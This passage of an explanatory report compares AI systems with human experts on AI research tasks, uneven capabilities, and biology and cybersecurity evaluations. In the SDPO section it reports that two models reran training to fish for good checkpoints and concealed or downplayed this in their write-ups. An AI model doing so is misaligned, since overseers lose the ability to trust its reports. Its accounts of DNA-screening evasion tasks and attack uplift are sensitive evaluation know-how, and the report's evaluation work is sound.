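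Nobody had tracked the hours people spent, so the researchers had to estimate them. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, worth 9.8% in total, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours per 1%. An AI model also read the code and discussion behind every record and estimated 10 hours per 1%. Its estimates were too low for the six records the contributors had described, so the researchers multiplied its figure by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

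This figure is very rough. The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that alone could put the cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. The estimates also leave out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking about the speedrun and discussing it, although the total for everyone's work over two years is only 1,650 hours. The cost also depends on how much others have already done. Before the 19th record, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, a 1% speedup cost about $200.

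For the AI curve, METR started six models from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on AI fees and computing over five days. Training times vary by chance, so the researchers reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and its final version was about 1.5% faster than the starting point. At the estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would produce a 4% improvement.

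The horizons change a great deal with the assumed cost of human work. METR gives them for three assumptions, and dividing each horizon by the cost of 1% shows how much improvement the AI had made by the time people caught up:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup at that point | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.1% | $160 | 0.2% |
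| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

If people cost $2,500 or more per 1%, the horizon in dollars is uncertain but the speedup is not, because both models have nearly levelled off. If people are much cheaper than that, they overtake the AI almost at once. It therefore makes sense to quote the speedup and the assumed human cost alongside the horizon.

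The speedrun's maintainer considered only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's speedup suitable to merge into the project. They rejected tricks that worked only for this exact target and described the AI's changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs", but praised GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data.

METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the speedrun, because their horizons are tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that went into it. This seems right for the models tested, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were not among them. The starting point also included some AI-generated improvements, which left less for the agents to find. But the agents' developers may have trained them on the speedrun, which would inflate their results.

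The company Prime Intellect saw similar limits when it ran its own agents on a version of the speedrun. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving.

### Equal computing

Jaffe and Sherburn limited computing instead of money. For each TasteVal problem, the experts and the AI models had 40 hours on a single GPU and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. The coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments for both sides without being told whether a person or a model had designed them.

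The researchers compare two attempts by finding when the stronger one first reached the weaker one's final score. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. Fable 5.1's figure was 1.68 on the seven problems it did not refuse, but the 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not have been more efficient than the experts.

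A model can be 2.3 times as efficient as an expert while scoring only slightly higher, because when both scores are rising slowly, a small lead in score amounts to a large lead in time. Suppose an expert makes 95% of their progress in the first 20 hours and the last 5% in the next 20. A model whose score is always about 5% higher would reach the expert's final score after 20 hours, so it would count as twice as efficient.

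This may be why TasteVal found two very different rates of progress. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Efficiency is the better guide for a company that is short of computing power and wants familiar kinds of improvement sooner, but final scores are the better guide to whether AI will get results that experts can't.

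Attempts with equal computing also differed greatly in cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, so for the price of one expert attempt, an evaluator could run it about 32 times and keep the best result. Most of an expert's cost was salary, since the 40 hours of computing allowed come to just $100 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume.

More money might also buy better results within a single run. The researchers made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised the total cost by 53% and its efficiency by 38%, but the 95% interval for the efficiency gain includes zero.

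TasteVal's problems all come with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. On four of them, the researchers didn't show Opus 5.0 its score or how it was calculated, and the model's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts could see their scores, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people working under the same conditions. With only four problems, the fall could also be due to chance.

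### Inventing a method

A test by Epoch AI appears to contradict TasteVal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt to have AI invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently published. SDPO improves a language model after its initial training by having it learn from its own mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had to develop a new method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

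GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% if the figure is corrected for its method slowing down training. The method also seems to have come from earlier work that the model had access to. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

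AI could do well on TasteVal and badly here for several reasons. One is that TasteVal did not require inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. It found none among the experts' solutions either. Of those, 72% combined published techniques, 20% followed existing recipes and 8% modified a known component. Opus 5.5 was therefore ahead of people who were also reusing and adapting known ideas.

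The two tests also use different human baselines. In TasteVal, the baseline was the best of a few experts working under the same limits as the AI. Epoch AI used a published success, and researchers seldom publish methods that fail. If twenty research groups had each received 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions, some would probably have found nothing as good as SDPO. The two models did not match a good human result, but Epoch AI's test did not measure how often people would match it on the same budget.

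Epoch AI also tested only one invention, using models older than Opus 5.5. Models released since then had probably learned about SDPO in training, so they could no longer be fairly tested on inventing it, but they still did not match the paper's score. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Since these models already had the idea, a lack of new ideas cannot be the only reason they fell short.

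The difference between the two results probably has more to do with the kind of problem than the size of the budget, even though 3,000 GPU-hours is 75 times TasteVal's 40. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gave an agent 11,000 GPU-hours to find the best mixture of training data for a model that works with images and text. The agent raised the model's score to 62.8%, from the 58.8% that the company's own researchers had reached after more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The agent could build on their findings, so its budget is not really comparable to theirs, but it clearly did not run out of useful things to try. Choosing a data mixture is a search among known options with a score to guide it.

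AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the related criticism that most tests of AI research cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. TasteVal and the speedrun are both tests of this kind, so their results are good evidence about improving a known score but weaker evidence about research in which someone must first decide what to measure.

### What counts as cost?

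Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates from METR's data that AI completes tasks at its 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. This figure covers only successful runs. At a 50% success rate, one success takes two runs on average, so the cost rises to 6% if failures cost as much as successes. Someone also has to check which run worked. If each check takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, two checks add 20%, bringing the total to 26% of a person's cost, most of it for checking.

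Supervising an AI takes more work when its own account of what it did is unreliable. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes it less useful. Researchers had to verify the agents' claims in both their project and METR's, and neither the figure of 15% of SDPO's gain nor the $3,300 horizon includes this labour.

Estimates of human effort can easily leave out failed ideas. The NanoGPT contributors spent most of their time on things that didn't work, which left little trace in the finished code. One contributor spent 40 hours reading and experimenting to set a record with a small change, which the AI model estimated at about seven hours' work. The estimate also omits people who tried but never set a record. The cost of using an AI usually includes its failed attempts, so leaving out people's failures makes human work look too cheap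 in comparison.

METR also counted the cost of computing for the agents but not for people. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. Leaving out people's computing makes little difference on NanoGPT, because the two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on it for 25 records between them. That is around $300 per record, compared with a few thousand dollars of labour. The omission would matter much more in a company whose experiments take thousands of GPUs.

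Inside such companies, AI is becoming a major expense. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, twice the cost of eight hours of a person's work at METR's assumed wage. Comparing a person alone with an AI alone leaves out people who work with AI. METR suggests measuring a third curve for them, but the experiment would be hard to organise.

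Equal time and equal money are very different tests when many copies of an AI run at once. Running a hundred copies for an hour costs a hundred times as much as running one, but still takes only an hour. If the concern is that AI could speed up a dangerous project, equal time is the more relevant comparison, provided that somebody can pay for the copies.

Copies working in parallel also partly duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of AI progress as proportional to R^λ, where R is the amount of research work and λ is below 1 when there is such duplication and at most 1 otherwise. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as much research would make progress only ten times as fast. The limits of parallel work also mean that TasteVal's efficiency figures do not translate directly into hardware savings. A researcher who is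 twice as efficient can finish in half the time on the same GPU, but may not be able to finish in the original time with half as many GPUs, because the results of one experiment cannot guide another that runs at the same time.

More copies of an AI may not make up for abilities it lacks. Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, work that AI cannot do eventually holds back everything else, however many copies are available.

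For the same reason, falling prices can raise an AI's expenditure horizon only so far. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. Lower prices let an AI reach the same performance for less money, but they don't raise the level at which its performance flattens. Opus 4.8 levelled off at a speedup of about 1.5% on NanoGPT, which people could match for about $3,750. Even if Opus 4.8 were free, its expenditure horizon could therefore rise only from $3,300 to about $3,750, whereas a model able to find another 1% speedup could raise the horizon by as much as $2,500.

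## Why can an AI be far ahead on one task and behind on the next?

AI systems can be far above people on some tasks and below them on others, which researchers call an uneven profile, or jaggedness. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers assume all adults share basic abilities to see, reason and communicate, and look only for the skills that set candidates apart. An employer hiring a physicist, for example, doesn't check whether she can count the mugs in a photograph. This assumption fails for AI systems because their abilities are so uneven.

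Mathematics and physics are among AI's strengths. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, up from a best score of about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which typically takes a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right.

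### Easy questions, asked again and again

Models still get some very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that most people can answer. Models from several companies fail both when asked how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them and when asked for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

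The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Under a stricter rule, a model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right in each of four runs. The five models passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five had perfect scores when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time.

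Passing a family takes 16 correct answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only 61% of families (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual pass rate of about 86% means the errors cluster in particular families, which makes them easier to plan around.

A person who randomly gets one question in a hundred wrong would pass 85% of families under the same rule, so the 86% doesn't show that AI is less consistent than people.

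The exam is also weak evidence of how often AI fails at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that are hard for AI. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to make an error in four runs on the original question in each family. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The failure rate on a random selection of easy questions is probably much lower.

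Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release. Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. If it keeps adding such questions, scores could stay flat even while AI improves.

### What goes wrong with pictures

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. More reasoning time helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbols, which suggests that models usually can't correct a misread picture by thinking for longer. The grid puzzles from Mitchell's group also suggest a problem with perception, since models sometimes misjudged a grid's size when they saw it as a picture instead of text. Perception has better support than the other proposed causes of uneven performance because,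 in both cases, researchers changed one condition and observed the effect on errors.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models at 522 visual tasks. It attributes 53% of the failures to perception, such as misjudging which way someone is facing. Another 41% were failures of latent inference, which means working out things that a picture implies but does not show. Only 5% came from faulty logic applied to the right facts. When at least five models failed the same task, a median of 80% of their failures had the same cause. If a firm uses one AI to check another's reading of a picture, both may therefore make the same mistake.

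Some visual abilities are much weaker than others, so "weak vision" is too broad a description. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities with 2,876 questions. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, the eight models tested all failed the same 16% of the questions in all three runs. The share was 62% for counting and 37% for recognising the content of text. GPT-6 Astra then ranked first outright in 11 abilities but trailed the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 Max in colour perception.

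People's performance is also uneven when measured against AI's, and on some visual tasks AI is ahead. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgement, including how a movement changes the layout of a scene. On questions about relations, such as which of two objects is closer to a third, people scored 87.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2%. On questions with a threshold, such as how many objects lie within a given distance, people fell to 71.3%, while GPT-6 Astra fell only to 85.6%. People also had trouble imagining the movement. On questions about the order of objects in depth where the movement changed the answer, they scored 54%, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

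It is still unclear why a model can judge distances well but count badly. The FlowBench researchers could not tell whether the models' strength came from their size, their training data or something else. Weak perception explains which answers go wrong in these tests, but explanations of why perception is weak are mostly conjecture.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

A common explanation for AI's strengths is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. The method needs a score for every attempt. A computer can check a program or a formal proof in seconds, but someone who picks a new research direction may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice.

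Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this some support. Progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not clearly speed up on WeirdML, which tests machine learning in a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before models learned to reason at length, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration there.

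Epoch AI offers the explanation as a possibility, and there are others. AI companies have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, so more money and better data may also have contributed. Progress is also easiest to measure where answers are easy to check, so researchers may have missed gains elsewhere. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, varying only the number of checkable tasks they practise on, and then compare them on tasks with and without easily checked answers.

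METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar contrast in agents' abilities. On MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. They can complete some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. METR found them much weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. The evidence included eight open-ended tasks, from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

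### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the staff found none of the designs useful. But the summary also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

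Newsroom America doesn't explain how both can be true. The bar may require only a competent attempt, not a test that METR would want to run. If so, models have gone from poor attempts to passable ones in a year, and an evaluator who hears only that no design was useful would miss the improvement. It would also help to know how often METR's staff consider a colleague's first design useful. If they did so only one time in five, a model as good as the colleague would have about a one-in-three chance of producing nothing useful in five attempts.

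The models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people in a direct comparison. Newsroom America gives no figures for the gap. How to interpret the gap depends partly on where the correct scores came from. If they were other people's judgements, people may have had an advantage because they tend to agree with one another.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work is needed. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experts have to spend time marking the work, and their standards may change as they see better work. To check whether judgement is improving, an evaluator could keep old designs and mix them, unlabelled, with new ones.

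### Training data and missing context

Language models have more factual knowledge than any one person, as Prunty and colleagues note, which is to be expected of systems trained on an enormous amount of text. The contents of that text might also explain some of their weaknesses. People seldom write down what they can see at a glance, so a model's training data may include thousands of pages about quantum mechanics and almost nothing about counting mugs. This explanation is plausible, but comparing finished models can't confirm it, because models with different training data usually also differ in size and training method.

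Training data can also make a model's abilities look uneven when they aren't. Psychological tests are short, and many have probably appeared in training data, in full or in close imitations. A model may do well on a test of understanding other people's beliefs because it has seen similar puzzles, then fail when the situation is new. Its ability would be the same both times, but the first test would overstate it.

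Missing context is another proposed cause. The newsletter Understanding AI observes that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Much real work depends on other people's work, starts with an unclear request and changes along the way. People also have trouble without context, as METR's contractors did when they fixed unfamiliar software.

OpenAI found that agents working alone succeeded on 79% of its internal research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The lowest rate is for programming, where training on checkable answers should have helped most. The agents may have lacked knowledge of OpenAI's systems, or the coding tasks may simply have been harder. Giving the same agent the same tasks with and without a colleague's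 notes would help separate these explanations.

The causes matter for risk assessment because they affect how long a weakness is likely to last. If an AI fails at a dangerous task because it lacks context, an attacker can fix that the same day by supplying a manual. If it fails because it misreads pictures, the attacker may have to wait for a better model or describe the pictures in words. An evaluator who doesn't know the cause should not assume the weakness will protect anyone for long.

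### Reporting a profile instead of a total

A single average hides all these differences. The ten-faculty profile that Burnell and colleagues propose would show many of them, because it gives a system's rank among people in each faculty separately. Eight of the faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text or movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
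- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate one faculty and that developers have not seen. They also want varied formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower anyone's score. An independent party should check the tasks and the results.

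They would also report the uncertainty of each result, which has at least three sources. The tasks may be poor or too similar, they may measure something other than the intended faculty, and the AI may answer differently each time. A profile based on one attempt at each task could therefore place a model near the top of the human range in a faculty where it still occasionally makes basic mistakes.

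Burnell and colleagues show profiles of hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are scarce for four of the ten faculties (attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition). Each faculty's result would also be an average, so an AI that judges distances better than most people but counts worse than most could score as ordinary in perception. The full taxonomy divides the faculties into narrower abilities, and an evaluator who knows which of these a dangerous task needs should report results for them as well.

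Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on 18 abilities. Performance varied more from one ability to another than from one company's models to another's. This fits the finding that models tend to fail visual tasks for the same reasons. It also means that switching to a competitor's model may not remove a weakness.

To find out where AI could be used, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was to their work. They combined the answers with the AI profiles into a suitability score. The score gives more weight to more important abilities, but it does not check whether the AI reaches the minimum level the work requires. Excellent memory could therefore make up for poor vision in the score, though not in a job that involves reading X-rays. Prunty and colleagues recommend the score for choosing which uses to test first, not as a substitute for testing.

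### When one weak step decides the result

Suppose a project has five steps and fails if any of them fails. An AI succeeds 99% of the time on four of the steps and 20% of the time on the fifth. A person succeeds 80% of the time on every step. If success on one step does not affect the chances on the others, the results are:

| | Average over the steps | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
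| AI | 83% | 0.99⁴ × 0.20 = 19% |
| Person | 80% | 0.80⁵ = 33% |

The AI has the higher average, but the person completes the project far more often.

Making the AI perfect at its four strong steps would raise its completion rate only from 19% to 20%. Raising its weak step from 20% to 34% would be enough to match the person's completion rate. If the weak step reached 80%, the AI's completion rate would quadruple to 77%, while its average across the steps would rise only from 83% to 95%. An evaluator who follows only the average could therefore miss the point at which an AI becomes able to do a dangerous project by itself.

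The calculation assumes that the AI gets one try at each step. If it can tell when the fifth step has failed and try again, up to ten times, its chance of passing that step rises to 89% and its chance of completing the project to 86%. The true figures would probably be lower, because an AI's repeated tries are often not independent. But a weak step gives much less protection if failure is obvious and has minor consequences.

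### When one strong skill is enough

A person can also do the weak step for the AI. If the person in the example does the fifth step and leaves the rest to the AI, the two complete the project 77% of the time. That is more than twice the person's own rate and four times the AI's. The AI's solo success rate of 19% is accurate but badly understates what the two can do together.

An AI can greatly increase a danger even when it is bad at most of the work. A fraud might have five steps, one of which is a long phone call in Japanese. The AI succeeds at the call 99% of the time but at each of the other steps only 20% of the time. Its average success rate across the five steps is 36%, and it would complete the fraud alone about once in 630 attempts. A criminal who speaks almost no Japanese succeeds at the call 1% of the time and at each of the other steps 95% of the time, so he would complete the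 fraud alone in fewer than 1% of attempts. If the AI makes the call and he does the rest, they succeed 81% of the time.

An evaluator who looked only at the AI's average and completion rate would have missed the danger of this fraud. To see it, she has to take the higher of the AI's and the criminal's success rates at each step. Multiplying these rates gives the chance that the two succeed together, if they know who is better at each step and lose nothing when handing over work. In practice the criminal may not notice the AI's mistakes, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

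The same comparison can show that an impressive skill adds little. If the criminal already spoke fluent Japanese, an AI that was only as good at the call as he was would not raise his success rate, though it could let him make many more calls.

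## How do AI systems compare with experts on tasks relevant to serious harm?

Testing directly whether an AI can build a biological weapon would be too dangerous, so evaluators give it a safer task that needs some of the same skills and compare its results with people's. The tasks used in biology, cybersecurity and persuasion leave out different parts of the dangerous activity, and the people range from specialists to online volunteers.

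### Troubleshooting questions for virologists

The concern in biology is that AI could give someone who wants to cause an epidemic the practical knowledge that only trained specialists now have. A beginner can follow a published method and still fail because of a small mistake that an experienced virologist would spot. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, measures this kind of knowledge with written questions. According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, VCT has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images. The questions cover methods that could be misused but leave out openly hazardous material.

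As in *SciPredict*, each expert who takes VCT or a test modelled on it answers a subset of questions suited to their specialism, so an influenza researcher need not answer questions about poxviruses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that experts taking tests of this format had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

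The experts averaged 22.1%. Since they answered in their own fields and the models answered everything, the comparison favours the people.

| Model | Version of the test | Model's score | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | Original | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Original | 52.0% | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | Revised, text only | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Anthropic's updated setup | 58% | 22.1% |

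*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists. A year later, GPT-5.5 outperformed all of them in SecureBio's tests. The figure for GLM-5.2 comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares 13 models that anyone can download. The last figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's capabilities and safeguards.

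The scoring rule makes the models' lead look larger than it would on single facts. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Suppose a virologist judges each statement correctly 78% of the time and her errors are independent. She would then get 23% of six-statement questions right (0.78⁶), while someone who judges 91% of statements correctly would get 57% right. These percentages are close to the scores of the experts and Mythos 5.1, so the gap between them could come from error rates of 22% and 9% on individual statements. That is still a large difference, and guessing cannot explain it, because random marking would get only one in 64 six-statement questions right on average.

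Differences of a few points between models mean much less. When Anthropic updated its setup for the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Comparisons with individual experts can also mislead when an expert has answered only a few questions. On World Class Biology, a SecureBio test of very rare knowledge, only one expert did better than GPT-5.5, and that person had answered just two questions.

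Government tests show a similar lead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own open-ended questions, more than 280 each in biology and chemistry, and compares their scores with those of people with doctorates or equivalent experience. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on troubleshooting. Experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, so a score 90% higher in relative terms would be about 84%, a lead of 40 percentage points. Models did not overtake the experts on questions with laboratory photographs until mid-2025.

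### What a written answer leaves out

The writer of a troubleshooting question has already noticed that something went wrong, picked out the relevant observations and, in VCT's case, listed possible explanations. But a novice in a laboratory may not notice that her cells are contaminated, or may describe them so badly that the AI diagnoses the wrong problem. She also needs manual skill, which takes practice, and may wait days to find out whether a step worked.

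The virologists who averaged 22% on VCT do this work for a living, so people can evidently succeed in a laboratory despite a low score. Reflection AI notes that VCT does not assess laboratory work or how much a model would improve a user's results, so a high score doesn't guarantee success there. VCT also doesn't cover the materials, production and means of release that a weapon would require.

AISI had some AI-written laboratory instructions carried out, which confirmed that they were feasible. This does not show whether a beginner could follow them.

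Some biological work is done on a computer, so an AI agent can do it itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with biologists on three such tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, disguising them from the safety checks of companies that sell DNA, and programming a laboratory robot. Every model did better than the median expert on all three. The experts' average scores were 33%, 22% and 20%.

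Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and they may have run short of time, since they averaged nearly five hours per attempt (175 hours in total) against a limit of five. Each task also required both biology and programming, and some experts lost marks through programming errors. The models therefore outperformed individuals working alone for at most five hours, and were not compared with teams that had weeks to spend.

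The robot task is one of the few in which researchers checked a computer result in a real laboratory. An older model, o4-mini-high, wrote programs for a robot that joined pieces of DNA from a commercial kit. All three experiments worked, and the model did better than in simulation. A human assistant set up the materials and passed error messages back to the model, which then corrected its programs. In simulation, the model had to check its own work and did not always do so thoroughly.

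Anthropic has grown doubtful about the disguising task and plans to drop it. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets, but the automatic marking can pass designs that would not work biologically and fail some that would, so it is hard to infer real capability from either a pass or a fail.

The best human reference for computer-based biology is a design task from Dyno Therapeutics. Participants receive measurements of some RNA sequences, without knowing what was measured, and have to predict the values for other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. These participants had two to three hours, and the models had a similar time limit. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the task as the most recent automated test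 that Anthropic has added for novel weapons.

Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of participants on design and above the 90th on prediction. One of its eight attempts beat the best person's prediction score. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top of the job market on this kind of task. This seems fair, although comparing the best of eight attempts with one attempt by a person favors the model.

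Anthropic's expert reviewers were less impressed by the model's scientific judgement. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. The reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten, figures that turned out to be guesses, and plans that ignored practical limits. The model also kept proposing the same design, however they prompted it. These faults hardly affect a score on short questions with known answers, but they could ruin a long project, particularly if nobody involved knew enough to catch them.

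### Puzzles from security competitions

The main danger in cybersecurity is that AI could break into computer systems without a skilled hacker, or let one hacker attack far more targets. Researchers usually test for this with challenges from capture-the-flag competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or website, and whoever exploits the flaw can read and submit the flag. A computer can therefore mark the answers, and the competitions provide human results at no extra cost.

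A common measure of a challenge's difficulty is its first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. Cybench, a widely used collection of these challenges, is one benchmark that uses it. First solve time depends on how many teams entered. If a challenge takes most teams four hours but two hundred teams try it, the fastest might finish in one. An AI that solves this "one-hour" challenge has done work that takes a typical team four hours, so its score understates its ability. First solve times can also overstate difficulty, because the clock starts when the competition does and a team may work on other challenges first.

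AISI relies on experts' estimates instead. It grades challenges by the experience a person would need, from under a year for an apprentice to ten years or more for an expert. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* mentions that GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes to solve a puzzle estimated to take a person 12 hours. These results show a big improvement in AI, but "expert-level" describes the estimated difficulty of a challenge, and real experts might also fail many of these challenges.

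Entering an AI in a live competition gives a more direct comparison. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an AI system that won a four-hour contest at Florida State University in November 2025, in which 22 teams scored. The system, which used an ordinary commercial model with standard tools, scored 215 points, and the next two teams scored 205 and 200. One event with a ten-point margin can't establish that the system is better than the people it competed against, and the paper claims only that an AI can win.

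*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and agent software on the challenges from another live contest. The best combination, which cost $96 in fees, would have placed second among the top ten human teams. Some challenges that were hard for people were easy for the agents, and vice versa, so the time people take to solve a challenge only roughly predicts how difficult it will be for an agent.

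*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports a larger cost difference. It puts the cost of a set of challenges at $109 for the AI tool CAI and $17,218 for people. The paper describes the tool's results in 2025 competitions as "competitive dominance", although its placings ranged from 1st to 22nd, the latter out of 8,129 teams.

### Ten professionals on a live network

Players know that every competition challenge contains a flaw, but an attacker on a real network has to search thousands of machines, most of which may have no useful flaw. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic comparison so far. Ten security professionals and several AI agents searched for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's consent.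 The professionals were each paid $2,000 for at least ten hours' work.

Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for how difficult it was to discover and exploit. The researchers built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one AI supervises others that investigate different machines at the same time. They ran one version with a mixture of models and another with GPT-5 alone, and counted only the first ten hours of each run.

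| | Total score | Reports submitted | Valid reports | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 13 | 13 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 95.2 | 11 | 9 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 90.0 | 8 | 8 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 11 | 6 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 7 | 4 | not given |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 | 5 | 4 | not given |

The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as an average American professional's salary. The $18 an hour given in the study's summary is for the weaker version, which beat half the professionals, one of them by only 0.2 points. Counting the professionals' time at the average salary, each valid finding cost about $66 from the stronger version, $30 from the weaker one and $87 from the professionals. The professionals'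 actual fee was up to $200 an hour, which would make their findings much more expensive.

These figures exclude supervision. A researcher watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them, and a member of the IT department monitored the network. A criminal would not need these precautions, but a firm testing its own systems would probably want them, which would remove much of the saving.

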